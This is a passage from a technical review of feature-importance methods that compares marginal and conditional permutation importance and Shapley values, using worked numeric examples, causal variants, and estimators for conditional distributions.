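1. Convert every feature to normal scores, which are the values with the same ranks in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict one feature's scores from the scores of the others, and calculate the errors.
3. Shuffle the errors and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to values with the same ranks in the original data.

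The new values always stay within the feature's observed range. The researchers prove that these values follow the correct conditional distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, which means that their normal scores are jointly normal. The proof does not cover dependence that correlations cannot describe, such as that between the lamp and its two switches.

For the ten-feature simulation, they calculated what a conditional method should find if the model were the true formula:

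| Feature | Coefficient | Shuffling, any correlation | Conditional draws, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| x3, x4, x5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| x6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x7 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| x8 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| x9 | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| x10 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the table repeats the independent features' values from the uncorrelated case, because in theory the correlation between x1 and x2 does not affect them. Borgonovo and colleagues list values about 5 per cent higher. With the rank-based method, the scores from linear models and neural networks nearly matched the theoretical ones, while those from random forests varied more. The conditional ranking puts x1 below x7, although x1's coefficient is twice as large.

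Ordinary shuffling gave misleading importance scores for a linear regression with interaction terms that predicted Boston house prices. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only about 84, so the shuffled rows must have produced absurd predictions. The rank-based method reduced that feature's score from about 220 to 0.72, and the score for crime from about 95 to 0.65. Property tax and access to highways became the most important features, as they were in a neural network. The random forest's scores changed much less.

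A lower score under the conditional rule does not by itself prove that the model extrapolated badly. The scores for x1 and x2 in the table fall by four fifths even though the true formula is correct everywhere. The Boston result is convincing evidence of bad extrapolation because shuffling made the model much worse than predicting a constant.

### Knockoffs and adversarial random forests

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, generated without using the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. To measure a feature's importance, the analyst replaces it with its knockoff and records how much the error rises.

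The exchange condition is stricter than necessary for this task, and a single set of knockoffs can give unstable results. In the Boston regression, knockoffs built from normal scores reduced the zoning score only to 54, while shuffled errors reduced it to 0.72. Two methods meant to approximate the conditional distribution can therefore give very different scores.

*Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) proposes cARFi, a method that handles numerical and categorical features together. It first shuffles each column separately to make fake cases, and trains a random forest to tell them from real ones. It then generates better fakes from the forest's leaves, which are the final groups of cases, and repeats the training until the forest does no better than guessing. The features should then be roughly independent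 within each leaf. To replace one feature's value in a case, cARFi picks a leaf that fits the case's other features and draws a new value from it.

If the minimum leaf size is very large, the leaves barely restrict the draw, so the result approaches ordinary permutation importance. If it is very small, the draw returns almost the original value, and even useful features score close to zero. In a simulation where only two of four features add information, cARFi performed about as well as a knockoff method designed for mixed data. Averaging 20 draws per case instead of using one made cARFi's results more stable and took much less time than generating 20 sets of knockoffs.

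cARFi can also condition on only some of the other features, which researchers call relative feature importance. Blesch and colleagues tried this on a random forest for bike rentals. Conditioning on the season alone greatly reduced the importance of temperature, and conditioning on the hour as well reduced it further. Whether it was a working day kept nearly all of its importance even after conditioning on everything else, as one would expect of a feature that the weather and the time of day do not predict.

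### Two near-copies of a useful feature

Suppose a building's electricity use depends on the readings of two thermometers on the same wall, T1 and T2, and on the number of people inside, P. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The thermometer readings have a correlation of 0.99, and P is independent of both. Electricity use equals T1 + T2 + 0.5·P, and the model has learned this formula exactly. The table gives the rise in mean squared error for the first three procedures and the fall in mean squared error relative to a constant prediction for the last.

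| Procedure | T1 | T2 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the feature | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Draw it from its conditional distribution | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Drop it and retrain | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Train on this feature alone | 3.96 | 3.96 | 0.25 |

Once we know T2, the variance left in T1 is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, so a conditional draw stays close to the real reading. A model retrained without T1 gives T2 a coefficient of 1.99 and loses almost no accuracy. Conditional draws give T1 exactly twice the importance that retraining does. Du and colleagues show that, apart from this factor of two, the two methods measure the same quantity under squared error.

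Each thermometer scores close to zero because it adds almost no information to the other. But removing both because of these low scores would raise the error by 3.98, or 94 per cent of the variation in the outcome. To detect this, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated features in pairs and retraining the model. *iLOCO* (2025) calculates a score by adding the increases in error from removing each feature alone and subtracting the increase from removing both, which gives −3.94 here. A strongly negative score indicates important features that can substitute for each other, and a positive score indicates an interaction.

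Permutation importance avoids this failure. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that its score need not shrink as two features become near-copies, provided that the model uses both. But the score then depends on how the model happens to divide its reliance between them. The formula 2·T1 + 0.5·P predicts almost as well, with an error of 0.02, yet shuffling gives T1 a score of 8 and T2 a score of 0. This can happen even with linear models, because their permutation scores accurately reflect the coefficients but the data barely determine what those coefficients are.

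Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider what a feature's importance would be if the feature were independent of the others. They conclude that when the correlation is perfect, the data cannot identify this quantity and any confidence interval for it would be infinitely long. For exact copies, reporting this is more honest than reporting an importance of 0 or 8.

### Which ranking answers which question

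Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider the low conditional scores as serious a problem as extrapolation. They want a score to reflect how a feature affects a given model's predictions, and the effect of T1 is the same whatever its correlation with T2. Their method adds up small changes near real cases, as an ALE plot does, but it keeps many separate curves instead of averaging them into one, and uses the variance of those curves as the score. In the thermometer example, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.25. In their tests, the rankings agreed closely with those from permutation importance when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it didn't. The rankings would still change if the model relied on T1 alone.

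Zhu and Apley's objection is sound when the goal is to describe a model, but the low scores are right for deciding whether to keep paying for a second thermometer. The most direct way to decide that is to retrain the model without it. If the concern is that T1 will break and return readings unrelated to the temperature, shuffling is the right test because it reproduces that failure. A building manager who can afford only one sensor should look at how well each feature predicts alone.

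*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) calls this last quantity "marginal importance", which readers could confuse with importance measured by shuffling. It can be high for a feature that the full model does not use, and zero for one that the model needs, for example when the outcome is the product of two independent features that each average zero.

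None of these scores is ideal for a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry a shared signal. Du and colleagues consider conditional importance suitable for selecting features but not for this purpose. They transform the features into independent ones, score those, and distribute the scores back to the original measurements, so that correlated features share the importance. Shapley values are another way to divide importance among correlated features.

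### Replacing parts of a neural network

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face a similar choice when they replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its output on another input. Using the output from a randomly chosen input follows the marginal rule, because it ignores what the rest of the network is processing. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the outputs of blocks in image classifiers with their averages. As controls, they made changes of the same size with scrambled content. In the smallest MambaVision network, the average difference in accuracy between the real replacements and the controls was close to zero, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points, so the damage from replacing a single block came mostly from the size and position of the change. In another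 network, DeiT-Small, some real replacements reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls. Replacing all the MambaVision blocks of one type at once reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate losses, so testing blocks one at a time understates their combined contribution, much as it does with the two thermometers.

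## Explaining one prediction with marginal or conditional Shapley values

Importance rankings describe how much a model relies on each feature over many cases, but a rejected loan applicant wants an explanation of a single prediction. Shapley values give each feature a positive or negative number for one case, and these numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction. The marginal and conditional versions use the same formula and differ only in how they fill in the features treated as unknown.

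### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 to divide what a group of players achieves among its members. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, in random order. No party has a majority alone but any two do, so the party that joins second turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though C has only 2 seats.

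To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players. A value function v(S) says what the model "predicts" for someone who knows only the features in the set S. With M features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that does not contain j.

The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature j joins the known features. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

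φ_1 = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1,2}) − v({2})],

where ∅ means that no feature is known yet.

Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and the shares for two games added together are the sums of the shares for each. The division meets these conditions for any value function, so we can't use them to choose one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the same uniqueness proof has been used to justify several methods that give very different results.

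Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and the results can be surprising even when the features are independent. Suppose a model returns x1 + x2, where each feature is 1 or 2. x1 is 2 in 90 per cent of cases, and x2 is 2 in 50 per cent. For a case where both are 2, x1 gets 0.1 and x2 gets 0.5, although they enter the formula in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi count such results as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that a value further from its mean contributes more to an unusual prediction. This is reasonable if the user wants a comparison with the average case.

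### One case under both rules

Suppose a model returns f = x1 and ignores x2. Both features are standard normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. To make this concrete, let x1 be a loan applicant's income and x2 the applicant's rent, both in standard deviations from the average, and let f be a credit score. For an applicant with x1 = 2 and x2 = 2, the value functions are:

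| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 = 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two rules differ only in the row for x2. The marginal rule sets everyone's rent to 2 and leaves their incomes unchanged, so the average score stays at 0. The conditional rule averages the scores of people whose rent is 2. For standard normal features, their average income is the correlation times the rent, or 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

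The marginal Shapley values are

φ_1 = ½·(2 − 0) + ½·(2 − 0) = 2,
φ_2 = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(2 − 2) = 0.

The conditional ones are

φ_1 = ½·(2 − 0) + ½·(2 − 1.8) = 1.1,
φ_2 = ½·(1.8 − 0) + ½·(2 − 2) = 0.9.

Both pairs add up to 2, the difference between this score and the average score of 0. The marginal pair shows the applicant that the score comes entirely from the income entry. The conditional pair describes how someone who learns the two facts in random order would revise their expectation of the score. Rent is very informative to someone who doesn't yet know the income, so it gets almost half of the credit.

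Now let the rent be −2, so that the applicant earns a lot and pays very little rent. The score is still 2, and the marginal values are still 2 and 0. In the conditional version, v({2}) changes to −1.8, which gives

φ_1 = ½·(2 − 0) + ½·(2 + 1.8) = 2.9,
φ_2 = ½·(−1.8 − 0) + ½·(2 − 2) = −0.9.

Low rent usually goes with low income, so learning the rent first lowers the expected score. Learning the income then raises it by 3.8, which is why income gets more credit than the whole prediction. The model doesn't use rent, so it would be wrong to read −0.9 as meaning that low rent hurt this applicant's score. But the conditional pair shows that the two features point in opposite directions, which the marginal pair doesn't show. This combination is extremely rare, because the difference between the features has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and a difference of 4 is almost nine standard deviations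 from zero.

### Which version the software computes

The kind of Shapley value a program computes depends on its settings. Since version 0.47, the SHAP package's tool for tree models has used a setting called "auto" by default. With this setting, the tool computes marginal values if the user supplies a background dataset. The suggested size in the documentation is 100 to 1,000 random rows. Without a background dataset, the tool follows the branches of the trees, much like Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence plots. Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, also computes marginal values by default.

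The branch-following method does not reliably give conditional values. If the trees in the credit example split only on income, the method has no split on rent to follow, so it returns the marginal values, 2 and 0.

Recent papers differ on which form is the norm. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form "standard", whereas *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) points out that recent software releases default to the marginal form.

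### The case for conditional values

In *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue that v(S) should be the best estimate of the actual prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. Under squared error, the best estimate is the conditional average. In the credit example, someone who knows that the rent is 2 should guess a score of 1.8. The marginal rule gives 0 whatever the rent is. Its mean squared error over the whole population is 1, compared with 0.19 for the conditional average.

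The researchers tested several methods on simulated data for which they could calculate the exact conditional values. With three normal features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP worked well when the features were independent, but every conditional method did better once the correlation exceeded 0.05. A harder test used a boosted-tree model with ten features that had skewed distributions with heavy tails:

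| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, marginal | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP, following branches | 1.181 |
| Conditional, assuming normal features | 0.377 |
| Conditional, using similar cases | 0.307 |
| Conditional, using similar cases when up to three features are known and assuming normal features otherwise | 0.199 |

The best method reduced the error by more than four fifths. However, this test uses the conditional values as the truth by definition, so it shows which methods estimate those values well, but not whether users should want them. In the credit example at (2, 2), the marginal and conditional values differ by 0.9 per feature. If we took the marginal values as the truth instead, even perfectly estimated conditional values would have an error of 0.9 per feature.

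Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. They sorted these into 12 groups of correlated features and added up the Shapley values in each group. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. They trust the conditional result more because of the simulations.

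A feature's marginal and conditional values can have opposite signs even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose the credit model returns x1 − 0.2·x2 instead of x1. At (2, 2) the marginal value of rent is −0.4, because entering a higher rent lowers the score. Its conditional value is +0.68, because people who pay high rent tend to have high incomes, and the higher income raises the score by more than the higher rent lowers it. A customer who asked whether their rent helped or hurt their score would get opposite answers from the two methods.

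Another concern is that the marginal rule can give the model implausible inputs. Frye and colleagues argued in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2020) that explanations should stay within the "data manifold", the region of feature combinations where real cases lie. Gnasso counts them among the advocates of the conditional version. In the credit example, the marginal rule computes v({2}) using inputs such as an income of −1 with a rent of 2, which practically never occur together. This does no harm when f = x1, because the formula is the same everywhere.

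It can do great harm with another model that fits the data equally well. Suppose the model returns x1, plus 10 whenever x2 exceeds x1 by more than 2. This happens in about four cases in a million, so test data would hardly ever distinguish the two models. But when the marginal rule sets everyone's rent to 2, half of the people have incomes below 0 and get the extra 10, so v({2}) rises from 0 to 5. The marginal values at (2, 2) become

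φ_1 = ½·(2 − 0) + ½·(2 − 5) = −0.5,
φ_2 = ½·(5 − 0) + ½·(2 − 2) = 2.5.

The conditional values are still 1.1 and 0.9. Because of a quirk that affects almost nobody, the marginal values would show the applicant that income slightly reduced the score and rent produced all of it. The marginal result is correct in that this model does use rent, but it would badly mislead an ordinary applicant.

### The case for marginal values

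Like M plots, conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model never uses. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, f = x1, and x1 and x2 are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The conditional Shapley value of x2 is +0.25 when both features are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0. Rent gets 0.9 in the credit example for the same reason. Shapley's condition that a player who adds nothing gets nothing still holds, because it applies to the value function, and learning x2 changes the expected prediction. But the user probably cares whether the model uses x2.

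Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect with real data. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional method still gave credit to the other seven.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives a weaker example against conditional values. Its model is x1 + x2, again with two features that are always equal. The marginal and conditional methods both give each feature 0.5 when the features are 1, and −0.5 when they are 0. No other case can occur, so the two methods always give the same explanation. Identical features cause a disagreement only if the model relies on them unequally.

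Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal rule by treating setting a feature as an intervention on the model's input, not on the person. Someone's income may well influence their rent, but typing a number into the rent field doesn't alter the income field, so the other inputs keep varying as they do in the population. In the credit example, changing the rent entry from 2 to −2 leaves the score at 2. The marginal values also stay the same, but the conditional values change. Janzing and colleagues therefore advise against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

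Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". With two features, the conditional values are the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions. If income determines rent, income gets 2 and rent gets 0. If rent determines income, income gets 0.2 and rent gets 1.8. The averages are the conditional values, 1.1 for income and 0.9 for rent. At (2, −2), the first assumption gives 2 for income and 0 for rent, the second gives 3.8 and −1.8, and the averages are 2.9 and −0.9.

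The two accounts can't both be true, and neither is true if a third factor determines both features. Rozenfeld concludes that using the conditional rule means mistaking correlation for causation, but considers the marginal rule's extrapolation a practical problem that analysts can often fix at least in part.

Rozenfeld's algebra is correct, but it only counts against reading conditional values as causal effects. People with a rent of 2 have an average score of 1.8 whatever the causal relationships are, and conditional values are calculated from such averages. The practical problem is also harder to fix than Rozenfeld suggests. For the model that adds 10 in four cases per million, an analyst would need a very large sample to notice the addition, and there are no data to collect on impossible combinations, such as pregnant men.

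Conditional values have a practical problem too. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income or rent, the only matching case is the applicant's own. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so both end up with 1. Sundararajan and Najmi averaged over cases with similar values instead and found that the results depended on how similar the cases had to be.

### A loan applicant and a fairness audit

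Many researchers now hold that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. Chen and colleagues argued this in 2020, using a refused loan and a study of genes in leukaemia patients as examples. According to Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, marginal values show how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a reference value, which suits debugging, while conditional values show how observing a feature changes the expected prediction. Gnasso also writes that the two versions measure different quantities and that neither is always preferable.

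The loan applicant in the credit example needs the marginal values, which correctly show that moving to a cheaper flat would not change the score. A conditional value of 0.9 for rent might lead the applicant to look for an expensive flat. Even the marginal values only describe how the score responds to changes on the application form. If the applicant moved for a better-paid job and both income and rent rose, the score would rise too.

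A fairness audit can call for the marginal value instead. Let x2 now be a person's age and x1 the number of years since they opened their first bank account, again with a correlation of 0.9. The model still returns x1. If the auditor wants to know whether the model uses age directly, the marginal value of 0 for age is the right answer. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional value could lead an auditor to believe that a model uses a protected feature when it doesn't.

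But the auditor may also want to know whether scores vary with age through other features, known as proxies. The marginal value of 0 could be mistaken for evidence that they don't, while the conditional value of 0.9 shows that someone who learned only this person's age would expect a much higher score than average. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that deleting a protected attribute from the data does not make a model treat groups equally, because proxies still carry the information.

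Ferrara proposes a test that uses the Shapley values of many people at once. The auditor trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if they have the same rate of favourable outcomes. In the age example, this test would work even with marginal values, because each person's marginal value for x1 equals x1, which has a correlation of 0.9 with age. So marginal values hide the proxy in a single explanation, but the auditor can detect it by comparing many. The auditor can't tell from either marginal or conditional values whether the bank has a good reason to reward a long banking history.

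The choice of reference case should also depend on the question. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that returns x1·x2 and a case where both features are 1. With (0, 0) as the reference case, each feature gets 0.5. With (1, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1, since only x2 differs. A refused applicant may prefer to be compared with people the bank accepted rather than with the average applicant. The marginal rule can make this comparison if those accepted applicants are used as the background data.

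### Adding causal knowledge

*Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19* (2022) points out that marginal values show only direct effects, so they can miss a root cause that acts mainly through other features. Suppose x2 in the credit example is education, which raises income. The marginal value of education is 0, even though education may have caused the high income that produced the score.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes intervening on the real features instead of the model's inputs and letting the other features respond according to a causal graph, as in a causal dependence plot. If education causes income, setting education to 2 raises expected income to 1.8. If income causes education, or a third factor such as family background causes both, setting it to 2 leaves expected income at its average, 0.

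Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and other colleagues introduced in 2020, use causal knowledge differently. In the usual form they keep the conditional value function but count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The table gives the values of x1 and x2 at (2, 2):

| Assumed relation | Causal values | Asymmetric conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 1.8 |
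| x1 causes x2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| A third factor causes both | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 |

In the first row, the asymmetric method gives education credit for everything it predicts about income, and income gets credit only for what education does not explain. The causal method counts both orders, so income gets more credit. In the last row, neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric method also counts both orders and gives the ordinary conditional values.

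van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply asymmetric values to genetics. Adding gene data to a model that already includes a patient's age, sex and stage of disease often improves its predictions very little, and researchers may conclude that the genes don't matter. But genes can affect the outcome by influencing the stage of the disease. A model that knows the stage already has part of the genes' effect.

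The researchers study 845 patients with colorectal cancer and require genes to come before disease stage. With genes, disease stage and one other factor such as age, this leaves three of the six orders:

- genes, stage, age
- genes, age, stage
- age, genes, stage

The genes therefore always get credit for what they predict about the stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues find that this captures the genes' indirect effect better than ordinary Shapley values do. In a small simulation, imposing the order clearly raised the genes' importance.

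They also argue that asymmetric values need the conditional rule, because an analyst who accounts for the direction of effects should account for correlation too. The credit example supports this. Under the marginal rule, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes 0 in either order, so restricting the orders changes nothing, as with every additive model.

The drawback is that the explanation now depends on the causal assumption. Reversing the arrow between x1 and x2 changes the asymmetric value of x2 from 1.8 to 0, and we can't tell from the data on these two features which direction is right. The direction is fairly clear for genes and tumours, but for income and rent it would be easy to argue either way.

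### Ruling out impossible inputs

Another group of proposals keeps the marginal rule but discards replacements that produce unrealistic cases. ManifoldShap (Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) estimates the region where real data lie and uses only replacements that keep the case inside it. Suppose that in the credit example this region is the strip where income and rent differ by less than 1, which contains about 97 per cent of people. For a rent of 2, the method averages all incomes between 1 and 3 in the whole population, so v({2}) is about 1.51. The Shapley values at (2, 2) are then about 1.24 and 0.76.

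This keeps the 10 that the model adds outside the strip from affecting the explanation. But rent gets substantial credit even though the original model ignores it, so the method loses the main advantage of the marginal rule. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, focus on cases where one feature exactly determines another. Their example is a bank's database in which age determines life stage, so every 35-year-old is "middle". A 35-year-old applicant asks why the bank refused a loan. Kernel SHAP identifies life stage as the main reason, with a value of 0.23, but its calculation includes 35-year-olds whose life stage is "older". RelShap finds such rules in the structure of the database and in the data, and uses only combinations of feature values that obey them. Here it gives life stage a value of 0 and identifies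 age as the main reason.

To test the method, the researchers built a model that returns 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus an extra amount that depends on life stage and appears only when age and life stage contradict each other. No real case triggers the extra amount. They then counted how often each method evaluated feature sets that led to a contradiction:

| Method | Feature sets with a contradiction |
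|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap always ranked age above life stage, while each of the other methods put life stage first for some people. Kernel SHAP did so more often as the extra amount grew. The conditional and manifold methods do better than Kernel SHAP because they avoid most contradictions, but they can't avoid all of them because they work with estimates.

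The test assumes that the model's behaviour on impossible inputs should not count. That is sensible for the refused applicant, but a programmer looking for hidden faults would want to know about the extra amount. On nine other datasets, the researchers found between 64 and 93 per cent of the feature sets that standard methods evaluated broke at least one rule, depending on the rules and the data. They did not test whether people find the corrected explanations more useful.

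Exact rules also don't help with ordinary correlation. Income and rent have a correlation of 0.9 in the credit example, but neither determines the other, so RelShap uses the marginal rule and returns 2 and 0. It would return the same values at a correlation of 0.999. If the two features were exact copies, knowing the rent would fix the income, and the values would jump to 1 and 1.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that rules found in small datasets can be false, and they let users inspect the rules first. When features are measured finely, almost no value occurs twice, so each feature can appear to determine all the others. An analyst who accepted such a rule for income and rent would get values of 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 0.

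### Questions that neither version answers

In *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues object to both versions. They argue that fixing the mathematical problems of either version requires further complications, such as causal assumptions, and that Shapley values don't suit what people usually want from an explanation. Rozenfeld replies to the first point that leaving out causal assumptions only replaces them with hidden ones, but this doesn't address the second point.

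The second point holds even without any correlation. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant's income and savings are both above average. The two are independent, and each is above average for half of the applicants, so the bank approves a quarter of them. For an applicant who falls short on both, knowing either feature is enough to predict a refusal. Each feature gets

½·(0 − ¼) + ½·(0 − 0) = −⅛,

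and the marginal and conditional values are identical because the features are independent. The numbers correctly divide the gap between this applicant's result and the approval rate. But they suggest that higher savings would improve the applicant's chances a little, when the bank would still refuse the loan unless the income rose as well. A person who wants to know what to change needs to see which changes would reverse the decision.

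Other users want the shortest list of features that accounts for a prediction. *MinShap* (2026) shows that a feature can add nothing once all the others are known and still have a positive Shapley value, because it adds something when it comes earlier in the order. In the credit example, rent has a conditional value of 0.9 although income alone determines the score. Keeping the features with the highest Shapley values therefore doesn't generally give the smallest sufficient set. *MinShap* replaces the average over orders with a measure designed to detect this redundancy.

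## Estimating conditional distributions and checking the result

The conditional values in the credit example were easy to calculate because we knew the features were normal with a correlation of 0.9. With real data, the analyst has to estimate how the unknown features vary for every set of known values. The marginal rule doesn't require this estimate because it only uses rows from the data.

A model with M features has 2^M subsets of features that could be known. The value function is the average prediction when no features are known and the model's own prediction when all are known, so the other 2^M − 2 subsets remain to be estimated. That is 126 subsets with 7 features and 16,382 with 14.

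Matching cases also run out quickly as we match on more features. Suppose we have 10,000 people and divide each feature into only five equally common ranges. If the features are independent, on average about 2,000 people match a given person on one feature, 80 match on three, and fewer than one matches on six. Exact matches on continuous features are even rarer.

*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an R package, also usable from Python, that offers most of the current estimators. The package can save time by sampling subsets of features instead of using all of them. Sampling in complementary pairs and correcting the weights matches the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with 5 to 50 per cent as many subsets. Treating each group of related features as a single player also reduces the number of subsets, for example from about 268 million for 28 features to 4,096 for 12 groups.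 The analyst still has to estimate v(S) for each remaining subset.

### Drawing values for the unknown features

Most estimators draw plausible values for the unknown features, run the model on each draw and average the predictions. The simplest assumption is that all the features are jointly normal, with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. The unknown features C, given the known values x_S, are then also normal, with

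mean = μ_C + Σ_CS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S),
covariance = Σ_CC − Σ_CS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · Σ_SC.

The subscripts pick out blocks of μ and Σ, so Σ_CS holds the covariances between unknown and known features.

For example, suppose height has a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, weight has a mean of 70 kilograms and a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation is 0.6. Their covariance is then 0.6 × 10 × 15 = 90. For someone 190 centimetres tall, the expected weight is 70 + (90/100) × 20 = 88 kilograms, and the variance is 225 − 90²/100 = 144, so the standard deviation is 12. If a model returns 1 for anyone over 100 kilograms and 0 otherwise, its conditional value at this height is the chance that weight is more than one standard deviation above 88, about 0.16. The marginal value is about 0.02, because 100 kilograms is two standard deviations above the overall mean.

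This method is fast because it needs only means and covariances, but it isn't suited to categorical features or to features that form separate clusters. It also misses dependence that correlations don't capture, such as the relationship between the lamp and its two switches.

A Gaussian copula drops the assumption that each feature is normally distributed. It applies the formulas above to normal scores, as in the rank-based importance method, and converts the draws back to the original scale. It also fails on the lamp data, and it can misestimate the dependence between features that move together more closely at low values than at high ones. The extra flexibility doesn't always help. In the test by Aas and colleagues with ten skewed features, the copula had a mean error of 0.526, compared with 0.377 for the plain Gaussian method.

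Another option is to take the unknown values from real cases that resemble the one being explained. Aas and colleagues measure the distance D between cases on the known features only, adjust it for their scales and correlations, and give each case the weight

exp(−D² / 2σ²).

With σ = 0.1 and height as the only known feature, someone whose height differs by 2 centimetres has a D of 0.2 and gets about 0.14 times the weight of an exact match. Someone who differs by 10 centimetres gets almost no weight. With a small σ, the average depends mostly on a few people and is noisy, while a very large σ weights everyone equally and gives the marginal result. Choosing σ separately for every subset and prediction takes a lot of computation.

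Weighting works well when few features are known, but does poorly when many are known because close neighbours become rare. The Gaussian formulas are often good enough then, since few features are left to fill in. Aas and colleagues therefore also combined the two methods. The combination did best in the test with skewed features, although the Gaussian method alone generally did best when the features were normally distributed. The shapr package lets users choose a different estimator for each subset size.

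Conditional inference trees handle numeric and categorical features together. For each subset of known features, the software grows a tree that splits the cases on those features wherever the unknown features differ significantly in a statistical test. It then samples the unknown values from real cases in the same leaf as the case being explained. This method assumes little about the shape of the distribution, but sampling from a large leaf ignores some of the dependence between features, and the number of trees doubles with every added feature.

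*Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2022) replaces all these trees with one variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data from a few random hidden variables. During training, the software hides different sets of features, and the network learns to fill them in from the others. The network handles mixed data and missing values, but it takes a long time to train and, like other neural networks, may fit poorly when data are scarce.

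If every feature is categorical and has few values, none of this is necessary, because the analyst can count how often each combination of values occurs, as we did for the 100 people in the pregnancy table.

### Predicting the model's output directly

Regression avoids estimating the distribution of the features. For each subset, the analyst keeps only the known columns of the real data and trains a second model to predict the first model's output from them. A regression fitted by squared error estimates the average of its target given its inputs, which is the quantity the conditional rule uses. In the credit example, regressing the score on rent gives a slope of 0.9, so the estimate at a rent of 2 is 1.8.

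This approach runs the original model only on real cases. The sampling methods can still produce artificial combinations, because they pair the explained case's known values with values drawn from an estimated distribution or taken from other cases.

The second model must be flexible enough to fit the conditional average. The default in shapr, linear regression, fails badly for f = x1·x2 with correlated normal features, because the correct conditional average given x1 is the parabola in the M plot and the best straight line is flat. The regressions also work only for the model whose predictions they were trained on, whereas an estimated distribution of the features can be reused for several models.

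Training a separate regression for each subset soon becomes slow. A surrogate regression uses one model for all subsets, with extra inputs that mark which features are known. It scales better, but has to learn many prediction tasks at once.

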